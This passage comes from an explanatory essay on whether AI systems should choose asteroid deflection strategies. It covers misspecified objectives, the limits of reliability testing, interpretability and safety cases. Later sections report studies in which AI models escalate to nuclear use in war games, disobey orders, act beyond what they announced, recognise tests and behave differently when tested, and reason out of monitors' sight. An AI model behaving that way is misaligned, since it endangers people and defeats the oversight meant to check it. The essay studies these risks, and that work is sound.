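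Pushing an asteroid while its path is still uncertain may not reduce the chance of impact. Suppose the asteroid could cross Earth's path anywhere along a line ten Earth diameters long, with every point equally likely and Earth somewhere in the middle. A push that shifted the crossing point by one Earth diameter would turn every hit into a miss, but it would also turn an equal number of misses into hits, so the impact probability would still be 10%. When the probability is this low, acting early should therefore mean preparing a mission that lets controllers delay the push until they know more.

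SMPAG's advice in the first half of the exercise followed this logic. The opening slides of NASA's *Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Exercise* (2025) give an impact probability of 1.6% for August 2024. Analysts estimated an 88% chance that it would drop below 1% by mid-December and a 7% chance that it would climb above 10%. By the end of October, the probability had reached 18%. SMPAG recommended starting the early design of two reconnaissance missions, a kinetic impactor, and an ion beam spacecraft "as soon as possible", but did not yet recommend building them.

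Designing a flyby spacecraft takes about the first of the three years before launch and costs much less than building it. Governments that paid for the design in October 2024 would know by the following autumn whether the asteroid was going to hit. They could then decide whether to pay for the rest, with a year of the work already done.

In April 2028, by contrast, governments would have lost launch dates and gained almost nothing by waiting for new telescope observations, which the mock warning said would begin in July 2029 and add little. The main reason to wait was to learn the asteroid's mass, which could still be anywhere from 2 to 7 billion kilograms, but a spacecraft that could measure it properly would not arrive until 2032. Cano and colleagues proposed sending a first group of impactors before that measurement, each light enough not to shatter even the weakest version of the asteroid,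 and a second group afterwards to complete the deflection.

Governments may wait for political reasons even when the calculation favors acting. Courthouse News quotes an anonymous participant in the April 2024 U.S. exercise who knew what they would prefer to do, "but Congress will tell us to wait". A machine that recommended acting at the right moment could help counter this delay, provided people accepted the value of L it used.

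### Would a better calculator settle it?

Better information would settle some of these disputes. According to *A Mission to Demonstrate Rapid-Response Flyby Reconnaissance for Planetary Defense* (Chabot, Atchison and colleagues, 2024), a reconnaissance flyby should usually fix the impact point to within about 100 kilometres. It should also show whether the asteroid is mostly rock or metal. Ice researchers might show that a partial deflection was either harmless or unacceptable. If engineers found that a southward mission was just as likely to work as a northward one, hardly anyone would still choose north, since south would expose fewer people and allow more methods. People don't have to agree on how much each goal matters when one option is at least as good on all of them.

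A program can also narrow a disagreement about values by working out which differences in values would change the answer. In the example with two or four ion beam spacecraft, going south has the lower expected harm as long as an impact in the northern corridor is at least 1.8 times as bad as one in the southern corridor. One official might think it twice as bad and another twelve times, and they could still agree to go south without settling who was right. An AI system could usefully search thousands of combinations of weights and report where the recommendation changes, without choosing any weights itself.

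Better calculation could not win over the official who cares most about the chance of no impact at all. A perfect calculator would give that person the same figures, 81% and 66%, only more precisely. Better calculation would therefore settle the choice only if the options didn't force people to give up one thing they value for another, and the options in this exercise do force that trade-off.

A stronger argument for delegation is that governments could agree on the values in advance and give them to the machine, as officials already do for the systems that destroy stray rockets. Schweickart wanted the world to agree on criteria for deflection before a specific threat appeared, so that reducing the risk to life and property would take priority over national self-interest. Every government has some reason to want a fair rule while its own people could still end up at either end of the next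 risk corridor, but once the corridor is public, each government knows which rule would suit it. Written criteria can also be inspected, unlike the private reasons of a few leaders in a crisis.

Governments have not done this yet. SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025), published seventeen years after Schweickart's proposal, lists a work item on criteria for deflection targeting, that is, where to move an impact point. The Romanian space agency had so far supplied one-page updates on this item. A report on the consequences of deflection missions, including failed ones, was still a draft under review.

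An agreement would also have to be far more exact than diplomatic texts usually are. A program could not apply "Minimise the risk to life and property" until someone specified how much property equals one life, whether a small chance of a million deaths is worse than a large chance of a thousand, and whether a person endangered by the mission counts the same as one already threatened by the asteroid. Diplomats often reach agreement by leaving such points vague. A government that accepted the weights when no asteroid was approaching could also reject them if the program recommended a deflection that would move the predicted impact point across its capital.

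If governments agreed on exact weights and stood by them, the case for letting a machine apply them would be much stronger. But they would already have settled the most contested part of the decision, and the machine would be working out what follows from it.

### When the objective leaves something out

Giving a machine the agreed values also carries a technical risk. A program that searches for the best option gives no weight to anything missing from its objective, so it will sacrifice any amount of the missing thing for the smallest gain in what the objective includes. Computer scientists call such an objective misspecified. The problem can arise even when the program works correctly, and a more powerful search can make it worse by finding more ways to sacrifice what was left out.

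The southward options are an example. Suppose officials ask a program for the cheapest ion beam mission whose intended result harms nobody directly. The program would choose a partial deflection into the Southern Ocean, which needs the smallest displacement and two spacecraft instead of four or five. NASA's map shows no direct damage to any population there. But the objective counts only people near the impact and leaves out ice. If a hit near Antarctica damaged the ice sheets, coasts all over the world could suffer, and the program would have counted that harm as zero. Cano and colleagues avoided this by supporting partial deflection only if evidence showed that it would not harm the ice sheets too badly or cause dangerous tsunamis.

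An objective can also cover too short a period. A deflection could meet the goal "Make the asteroid miss Earth in April 2041" and still send the asteroid through one of the gravitational keyholes near Earth. These are small regions of space, some only about a kilometre across, where Earth's gravity would bend the asteroid's path just enough to make it hit Earth years later. Schweickart therefore counts a deflection as successful only if it also prevents any return in the near future. He suggests a strong push first, then a gravity tractor to make fine corrections.

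Even a sensible-sounding goal, such as maximising the chance of success, omits some considerations. *How to Deflect an Asteroid*, a news article, describes a framework from Sung Wook Paek and colleagues at MIT for choosing the mission most likely to succeed, given the uncertainty about the asteroid. That goal is useful to engineers comparing spacecraft, but if it were the only objective for 2024 PDC25, the decision would ignore who lives under each corridor and might well favour a nuclear push to the north.

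Once officials notice a gap in one of these objectives, they can fix it by adding a penalty for damage to ice, ruling out keyholes, or weighting the success rate by population. Knowing when the list is complete is harder, because they have no earlier attempt at the deflection to show them what they forgot. As a partial safeguard, the program could return several good options whose side effects differ as much as possible, instead of only the highest-scoring one. Specialists in ice, law or public health could then check these options for harms that the score does not include.

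A general AI model might consider the risk to the ice sheets without being told to, because its training covered far more than orbits. That would be an advantage over a fixed program. But the model would still have to decide how much weight to give an uncertain risk to the ice against a better chance of saving Kananga, a city in the impact zone. If it chose that weight itself and acted on it, it would be making a value judgement that no government had approved.

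## Can reliability be shown for a decision never made before?

Even if governments agreed on the weights and asked an AI system to apply them, they would still want to know how often it would choose badly. Engineers usually estimate this by counting a machine's failures over many uses. Nobody has ever chosen a deflection for a real threat, so the evidence has to come from exercises, simulations and other indirect sources.

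### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a system has faced n test cases and made no mistakes. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how high p could be before a clean run became implausible, and they usually draw the line at a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a system completes n independent trials without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Showing that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 flawless trials. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, and testers would need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim.

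| Flawless trials | Failure rates they rule out |
|---|---|
| 1 | Above 95% |
| 5 | Above 45% |
| 59 | Above 5% |
| 300 | Above 1% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |

The shortcut doesn't work for very small numbers of trials. For five trials it gives 60%, while the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/5), gives 45%. A system that chose wrongly 45% of the time would still get through five exercises without a mistake about one time in twenty.

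*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses a formula that gives a best guess, rather than an upper bound, for someone who starts with no opinion about the success rate. After n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five flawless exercises, the chance of success on the sixth is therefore 6/7, and the chance of failure is one in seven. Someone who knows the system well might reasonably be more confident, but the extra confidence would come from that knowledge, not from the exercises.

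### The limits of testing

Littlewood and Strigini considered much stricter targets, such as the rule that critical systems on an airliner should have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They showed that after a system has run for some period without failure, someone with no prior opinion of its reliability can give only even odds that it will run without failure for the same period again. Giving even odds on a billion more hours would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing.

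Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating test times. If a flight-control program may have only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, it must run for an average of about ten billion hours between failures. Running one copy until it failed would take an average of 1.1 million years, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once until one failed.

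Repairing faults as they appear is of limited help, because the common faults show up first and the rare ones remain. Butler and Finelli used data from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the airliner target after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last fault. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

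Engineering standards partly reflect this argument. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, another part of the standard recognises that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

A deflection system would not need to be nearly so reliable. The airliner target is strict because airliners fly so much. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. A deflection system might make one decision in a century. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that their argument does not apply to a system that receives inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. If the system receives one input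 a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 16 days.

If an AI agent took an hour to work through an invented asteroid threat, a hundred copies could finish 3,000 cases in 30 hours. Running enough trials would therefore be easier than making the test cases resemble a real threat and knowing whether each answer was right.

Butler and Finelli mention that checking an answer can take longer than producing it. For a deflection, part of the answer may be impossible to check. Testers can count missed launch dates, wrong orbits and overlooked keyholes, but they can't call a choice between north and south a failure until someone has decided how to weigh putting fewer people at risk against a better chance of no impact.

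Test results also apply only to the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and that engineers can gain confidence in the repaired program only by running it again for a long time. AI developers often replace models within months, while a deflection campaign can last more than a decade. Governments would have to keep using an ageing model or repeat the tests for each successor.

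### When the simulator is wrong

Nearly all of the 3,000 cases would have to be simulated, and a simulated trial is only as good as the simulator's physics and assumptions. If the AI system was built on the same assumptions, the tests could not reveal errors in them.

Suppose a system learned from a simulator in which every asteroid has a density of 3,000 kilograms per cubic metre, the figure the Deflector Selector used. It plans an impact that should change the asteroid's speed by 10% of its escape velocity, the limit planners generally used in the 2025 exercise to avoid breaking an asteroid up. The real asteroid is the same size but has the density now estimated for Dimorphos, about 1,540. It has roughly half the expected mass, so the same impact changes its speed by almost twice as much. Its weaker gravity also lowers the escape velocity by more than a quarter. The impact would therefore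 change the asteroid's speed by about 27% of its escape velocity, well over the limit, even though the system had passed every simulated trial.

A simple formula describes how much this matters. Let s be the chance that the simulator is wrong in a way that affects the choice, f the system's failure rate if the simulator is right, and g its failure rate if the simulator is wrong. The overall chance of failure is

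(1 − s) × f + s × g.

Suppose s is 10% and g is 50%. After 3,000 flawless trials, f is at most 0.1%, so the overall chance of failure could still be 5.09%. After a million, it could still be 5.00%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the simulator, and more simulated trials cannot reduce that part.

Researchers can reduce a simulator's error by comparing its predictions with real events, but they have very few. DART is the only full-scale deflection test, and its result fell well outside the standard predictions. Laboratory impacts are cheaper, but their targets are millions of times smaller than an asteroid, so researchers have to extrapolate from them too.

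Even a simulator with perfect physics could leave out the kind of case that eventually occurs. Computer scientists use the term distribution shift for a systematic difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it encounters in use. Pneo, the proposed program for sorting asteroid candidates, had this problem. Its advantage over the older program shrank on real data, and an early version failed on objects fainter than any in its population model.

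Pneo's developers could discover that fault using hundreds of real candidates, whereas a deflection system's first real case might be the one that matters. The object could be one of a pair of asteroids, or a comet whose jets of gas keep changing its orbit. Two observatories could disagree, or a government could withhold data. Testers can include all of these situations, but not ones they haven't thought of. An advanced model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently in a real emergency.

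Engineers often deal with unfamiliar conditions by testing a structure under a heavier load than it will ever carry. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this doesn't work well for software. A bridge that holds 100 tonnes will almost certainly hold 50, but programs tend to fail on particular combinations of inputs, which need not be extreme. Software that handles a kilometre-wide asteroid correctly could still fail on an ordinary one with an unusual rotation.

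### Proving that a program is correct

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, so there is no need to sample. A computer can check the proof step by step. Writing such proofs used to take experts years, so few projects attempted it, but AI has greatly reduced the work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years.

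Many planetary defense programs would benefit from this kind of proof. Pneo's early fault, for example, was a division by zero. Anyone who tried to prove that the denominator could never be zero would have failed, and would have found the fault before the program processed data on a real asteroid. Engineers could similarly prove that guidance software never fires a thruster after the cut-off time, or that a planning program rejects every path that passes through a listed keyhole.

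But a proof cannot establish that the specification is right. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to write, the difficulty moves to choosing the specification and the assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. A program could provably choose the cheapest mission that makes an asteroid miss Earth in 2041, and the mission could still fail because the asteroid is twice as heavy as the program assumed.

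Proving that a general model's judgement is sound is harder still, because nobody has precisely specified what makes a good deflection choice. Engineers could instead put a small program, proven correct, between the model and the spacecraft to block any plan that breaks a fixed limit. That would rule out some disastrous plans, but it would not help the model choose well among the rest.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

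Some researchers try to estimate a failure rate without waiting for failures. Language models, which produce text, answer with some randomness, so a request that nearly always gets a safe answer will occasionally get a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this chance for each request and called it the elicitation probability. It gives testers more information than a pass or fail result, because a 1% chance of a harmful answer is a warning even if none has appeared yet.

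They found that the riskiest requests follow a pattern. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches. For large n,

−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that researchers fit to the ten riskiest requests in the test. Each time n grows tenfold, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The values of −ln Q are 6.9 and 4.6, so the factor is two-thirds. The forecast is then 4.6% for the riskiest request in 10,000 and about 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

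Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low, the more dangerous kind of error. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, but they caution that such answers may not reflect what it does in open-ended situations.

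Testers of a deflection system could vary the wording and data of an asteroid file in thousands of ways and forecast how likely the worst variation is to produce a plan with a known kind of error. If small changes in wording could cause such an error, nobody should rely on the system. But the method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't (distribution shift), which is the main worry with an asteroid unlike any in the tests.

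Other researchers look inside the model. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compare ways to estimate how often a small model would produce a particular word or part of a word when this is too rare to observe by sampling. One type of method searches for inputs that trigger the output, then corrects for how unusual those inputs are. Another splits the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs into two components, then recombines components from different inputs to create many artificial cases. The search methods had lower average error in the paper's tests.

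Later work found problems with both methods. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest outputs the search often finds no trigger, so the estimate is zero. Recombination tends to overestimate because it treats the two components as independent when they are not.

Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one input in ten moves the model's internal activity a certain distance towards the output, one in ten of those moves it further, and so on for nine steps, the output's probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. This method often did better than recombination when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. Recombination could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate, and a safety team might reasonably prefer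 overestimates.

These experiments covered probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but only in models with at most four layers, which are far smaller than any model that could plan a mission. They also defined failure as a single piece of text, whereas a bad deflection plan could take countless forms and might contain no single sentence that is wrong. The estimates also depend on a specified range of inputs, and nobody can specify the range from which the next dangerous asteroid will come.

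### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is computing by examining its internal activity. It could provide evidence about the actual decision, which statistics cannot. While a model was planning a real deflection, researchers could check its internal activity for signs that it was using the wrong density for the asteroid or treating the emergency as an exercise.

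Some tools can already do part of this. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried much of the information. The tool helped Anthropic find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its answers. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

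A complete account of how a model works might justify much more confidence, but it now looks distant. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from this aim towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic monitors its models with tools that translate their internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

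Lindsey also explains why such tools are becoming more necessary. People can often catch a problem by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers do not yet understand their limits well.

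Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks this kind of evidence can show that a model has harmful aims, but that failing to find any "tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). A worrying result would therefore be a good reason to stop a model from choosing a deflection, but a clean result would be a much weaker reason to let it proceed, because the tool might have missed the part that mattered.

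### Building a safety case

No single kind of evidence is enough, so engineers in other fields combine several kinds in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's Ministry of Defence, for example, has asked contractors to submit reliability cases for software instead of requiring them to follow a prescribed development process. The contractor has to state what the system must achieve and give evidence that it does.

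A safety case for an AI system that recommends deflections might rest on these five claims.

| Claim | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The supporting software computes what its designers intended | Formal proofs | The specification may be wrong |
| The AI system chooses well in the test cases | Thousands of simulated trials | The simulator may share its errors |
| The real asteroid resembles the test cases | A reconnaissance mission | Its interior may still be unknown |
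| The system is not pursuing some other aim | Behavioural tests and internal monitoring | A clean result is weak evidence |
| The objective is the right one | Agreement among governments | No such agreement exists |

Suppose reviewers are 95% sure of each of the five claims. If their doubts are independent, the chance that all five claims hold is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If the doubts overlap completely, the chance is 95%, and at worst, if they don't overlap at all, it is 75%. The system could still choose well if a claim failed, but the failure rate given in the case would no longer be supported. Reviewers with this much doubt could not honestly promise a failure rate of one in 1,000, however many simulated trials the system had passed.

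Littlewood and Strigini studied how much confidence can be gained by combining different kinds of evidence. If a developer has a good record and its new product also passes a long test, people should be more confident than either fact alone would make them. They calculated that the gain is modest and far too small to reach the airliner target.

Quantifying reliability is still worthwhile where engineers can do it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. In the deflection example, engineers could measure an error rate for the orbit software, but not for the choice of direction.

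A safety case also helps reviewers decide what evidence to collect next. Another million simulated trials would add little support for the five claims above, while a reconnaissance mission would make the third much stronger. Governments have other reasons to want that mission, but it would also be one of the best ways to find out whether an AI system's test results apply to the asteroid in question.

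### Do people have a better record?

Someone who favours using AI could reply that people would fail the same test, because no president, space agency or international panel has ever chosen a deflection for a real threat. To show a failure rate below 5% through exercises alone, human decision makers would need 59 flawless ones in a row, or 59 years of annual exercises. The 2024 American exercise took two days and ended before anyone chose a deflection.

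This is a good reply to anyone who demands proof of reliability from a machine but not from people. Littlewood and Strigini accept a version of this argument for robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable machine could reduce the overall risk because human surgeons are known to make mistakes. Governments will have to decide somehow when an asteroid is coming, so the useful question is whether an AI system would decide better than the people it replaced.

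Comparing an AI system with human experts is easier than establishing its absolute reliability. Testers could give both the same invented threats and have judges score the plans without knowing who wrote them. An error in the simulator would often affect both sides, so the comparison could still be informative even if neither side's measured failure rate was accurate. But the comparison would unfairly favour the AI system if it had trained on the same simulator. Testers would also have far fewer human results, because they could run the AI system on thousands of asteroids, while a panel of experts might need two days for each one.

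A fair comparison would also have to consider how people and AI models fail. People have made other high-stakes decisions for centuries, and their typical mistakes are familiar. Leaders delay, favour their own country and defer to whoever is most senior. Institutions have developed partial remedies, such as second opinions and published criteria. The failures of AI models are less familiar and can change with each new version. A model that made slightly fewer mistakes than a human panel could still be the worse choice if nobody could predict or contain its mistakes.

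It also matters whether different advisers make the same mistakes. Suppose three programs vote on an answer and each fails on one in a million inputs. If their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such failures are independent. They ran 27 versions of a program, all written to the same specification, on a million inputs each. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

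According to Littlewood and Strigini, separately written programs can fail together partly because some inputs are harder, so several programmers handle them wrongly. Suppose two advisers are each wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If instead 5% of cases are so hard that both always get them wrong, and their remaining errors are independent, both are wrong in about 5.3% of cases. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini still find clear evidence in their review of this research, *Modelling software design diversity*, that using separately written versions improves reliability to some extent.

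A hundred copies of one AI model would therefore provide little more assurance than one copy, because they would share blind spots. Models from different companies might differ more, but they learn from much of the same text and would use the same asteroid data. Human experts also share that data and many textbooks. An AI system could be most valuable where its mistakes differ from the experts' mistakes, even if it was no more accurate overall, provided people had a sound way to resolve disagreements. Nobody has measured how much AI and human mistakes overlap for deflection decisions.

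People can also be held to account in ways that a machine cannot. A minister who moves the risk from one country to another can face questions in parliament, lose office or appear before an inquiry. This gives the minister a reason to take care and the people affected someone to challenge, though it doesn't make the choice correct. An AI system can produce a written justification, but it cannot lose office or pay compensation.

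Accountability would be weaker for a deflection than for most political decisions, though. In the 2025 exercise, governments had to choose in 2028 and the asteroid would arrive in 2041, when most of the officials who made the choice would probably have left office. Their states would remain legally responsible for the mission.

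## How do advanced AI models behave in simulated crises?

Researchers can't observe general AI models making real asteroid deflection decisions, but they have put such models in charge of many simulated emergencies, mostly wars. Although none of the experiments below involved an asteroid, they show how models handle irreversible choices, how they respond to deadlines, and whether they give the same answer when asked again.

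### Nuclear war games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models run invented countries in a war game. Most of the models escalated, some started arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

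*Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 14,400 simulations in which 12 models acted as autonomous agents. Some agents took catastrophic actions without being prompted, and some disobeyed orders. Stronger reasoning often made such behaviour more likely. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose it, so the results don't show how often it would occur elsewhere.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set up longer games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two nuclear-armed powers, and the 21 games lasted 329 turns in all. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

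At least one side made nuclear threats or displays in every game. Claude reached the use of tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents. No model picked any of the eight options for giving ground, even when losing.

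GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The sample is also small, as each model played a side only 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself. No people played the same games for comparison.

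Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at nuclear levels it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70% of its actions. A model's record on minor choices may therefore not predict its conduct on the largest one. This doesn't show that Claude would deceive the people it works for, because bluffing a rival is a legitimate move in a crisis simulation.

Few of these studies include people, but Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

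### Country, wording and repetition

Jensen and colleagues' own study is much less detailed than Payne's games but has far more answers. They gave eight models 151 short multiple-choice scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times. This produced about 380,000 answers.

In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose to use them in more than 2% of answers.

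The rate of nuclear threats and use averaged 31% across the models when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser might take them into account. The wording had a smaller effect. Sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

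Models often answered the same question differently across runs. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. If every question were equally difficult, a model would match this rate by giving its usual answer about 84% of the time (0.84⁵ ≈ 0.43). For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of answers.

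The study's main weakness is that models had to pick from a list, whereas a real adviser could ask for more information or propose a conditional offer. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time. The study also has no correct answers or human answers to compare the models' choices with.

Other experiments found larger effects from wording. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a simulated dispute between allies over Greenland, in which all eight models escalated more after reading text about coercion. Mistral Large 3, for example, escalated in 21% of rounds, up from 5%. Text that stressed international norms reduced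 escalation.

An accurate briefing on an asteroid could also begin with either the people a southward push would protect or the people it would newly endanger. Officials would want to know whether a model recommends the same thing in both cases.

### Forecasting and diagnosis

Models have done much better on some other tasks that require judgement under uncertainty. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026).

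Metaculus also compares teams of people and AI systems directly. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Ben Wilson reports that ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems were statistically tied on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points in spring 2025. This is strong evidence because nobody knew the answers at the time of the forecasts, so the AI systems could not have learned them in training.

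Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compared how well its system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. These gaps are large, though specialists might have done better on the hard cases, and simulated patients are easier to manage than real ones.

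The diagnosis task resembles part of an asteroid decision. A doctor has to choose which tests are worth their cost and delay before starting treatment, much as governments have to decide whether to send a reconnaissance mission before a deflection. Forecasting skill would also help in estimating whether a spacecraft will be ready by its launch date, or whether new observations will push an impact probability above 10%.

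But diagnosis and forecasting both offer many cases with known answers, so researchers can count errors and developers can use them to improve the system. These results are therefore good evidence for letting AI estimate the probabilities used in a deflection decision, but much weaker evidence for letting it choose between north and south. That choice has no known correct answer to check against and, as the limits of testing showed, there are far too few real cases to evaluate it.

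### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that can tell may behave differently. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in *EvalDetectBench* by showing 12 models a mix of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model several questions about each transcript, then scored the transcript by how often the model's answers classed it as a test.

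A randomly chosen test transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen real one 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than older ones from the same company. The transcripts came from public sources and may differ from a company's usual traffic.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's own traffic to compare how often GPT-5.2 showed three signs of evaluation awareness in tests and in real conversations.

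| Sign of evaluation awareness | In tests | In real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Labels the conversation a test when asked directly | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasons about how people are overseeing or grading it | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |
| Writes in its reasoning that this is a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as people intend) | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |

The last row covers only tests of alignment. GPT-5.2 mentioned such tests much less often than it could identify them when asked, so a model's failure to mention a test is not evidence that it treats the situation as real. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports this by showing that researchers could use the internal activity of each of six models to tell test prompts from real ones better than chance.

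A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of high and low values for five factors: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model rated every scenario ten times as written and ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start, for a total of 12,800 ratings.

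The extra sentence cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and willingness fell in all 20 models. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models' answers without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 models' answers with it. Chupilkin attributes this change mainly to models giving less weight to success and domestic support. The evidence that they gave more weight to civilians was mixed.

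This matters for deflection because the choice between north and south also trades the chance of success against the number of people in danger. Governments could approve a model based on how it balances the two in tests, then find that it balances them differently in a real emergency. However, the experiment used an unusually blunt sentence, and a subtler hint might have less effect. OpenAI acknowledges in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests show.

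One remedy is to build tests from real use. Williams and colleagues took the openings of real conversations and had a new model write the next reply. In these tests, GPT-5.2 showed each of the three signs of evaluation awareness at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations. But a test of asteroid deflection can't be built this way, because there are no real conversations to start from.

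### Mistaking an emergency for a test

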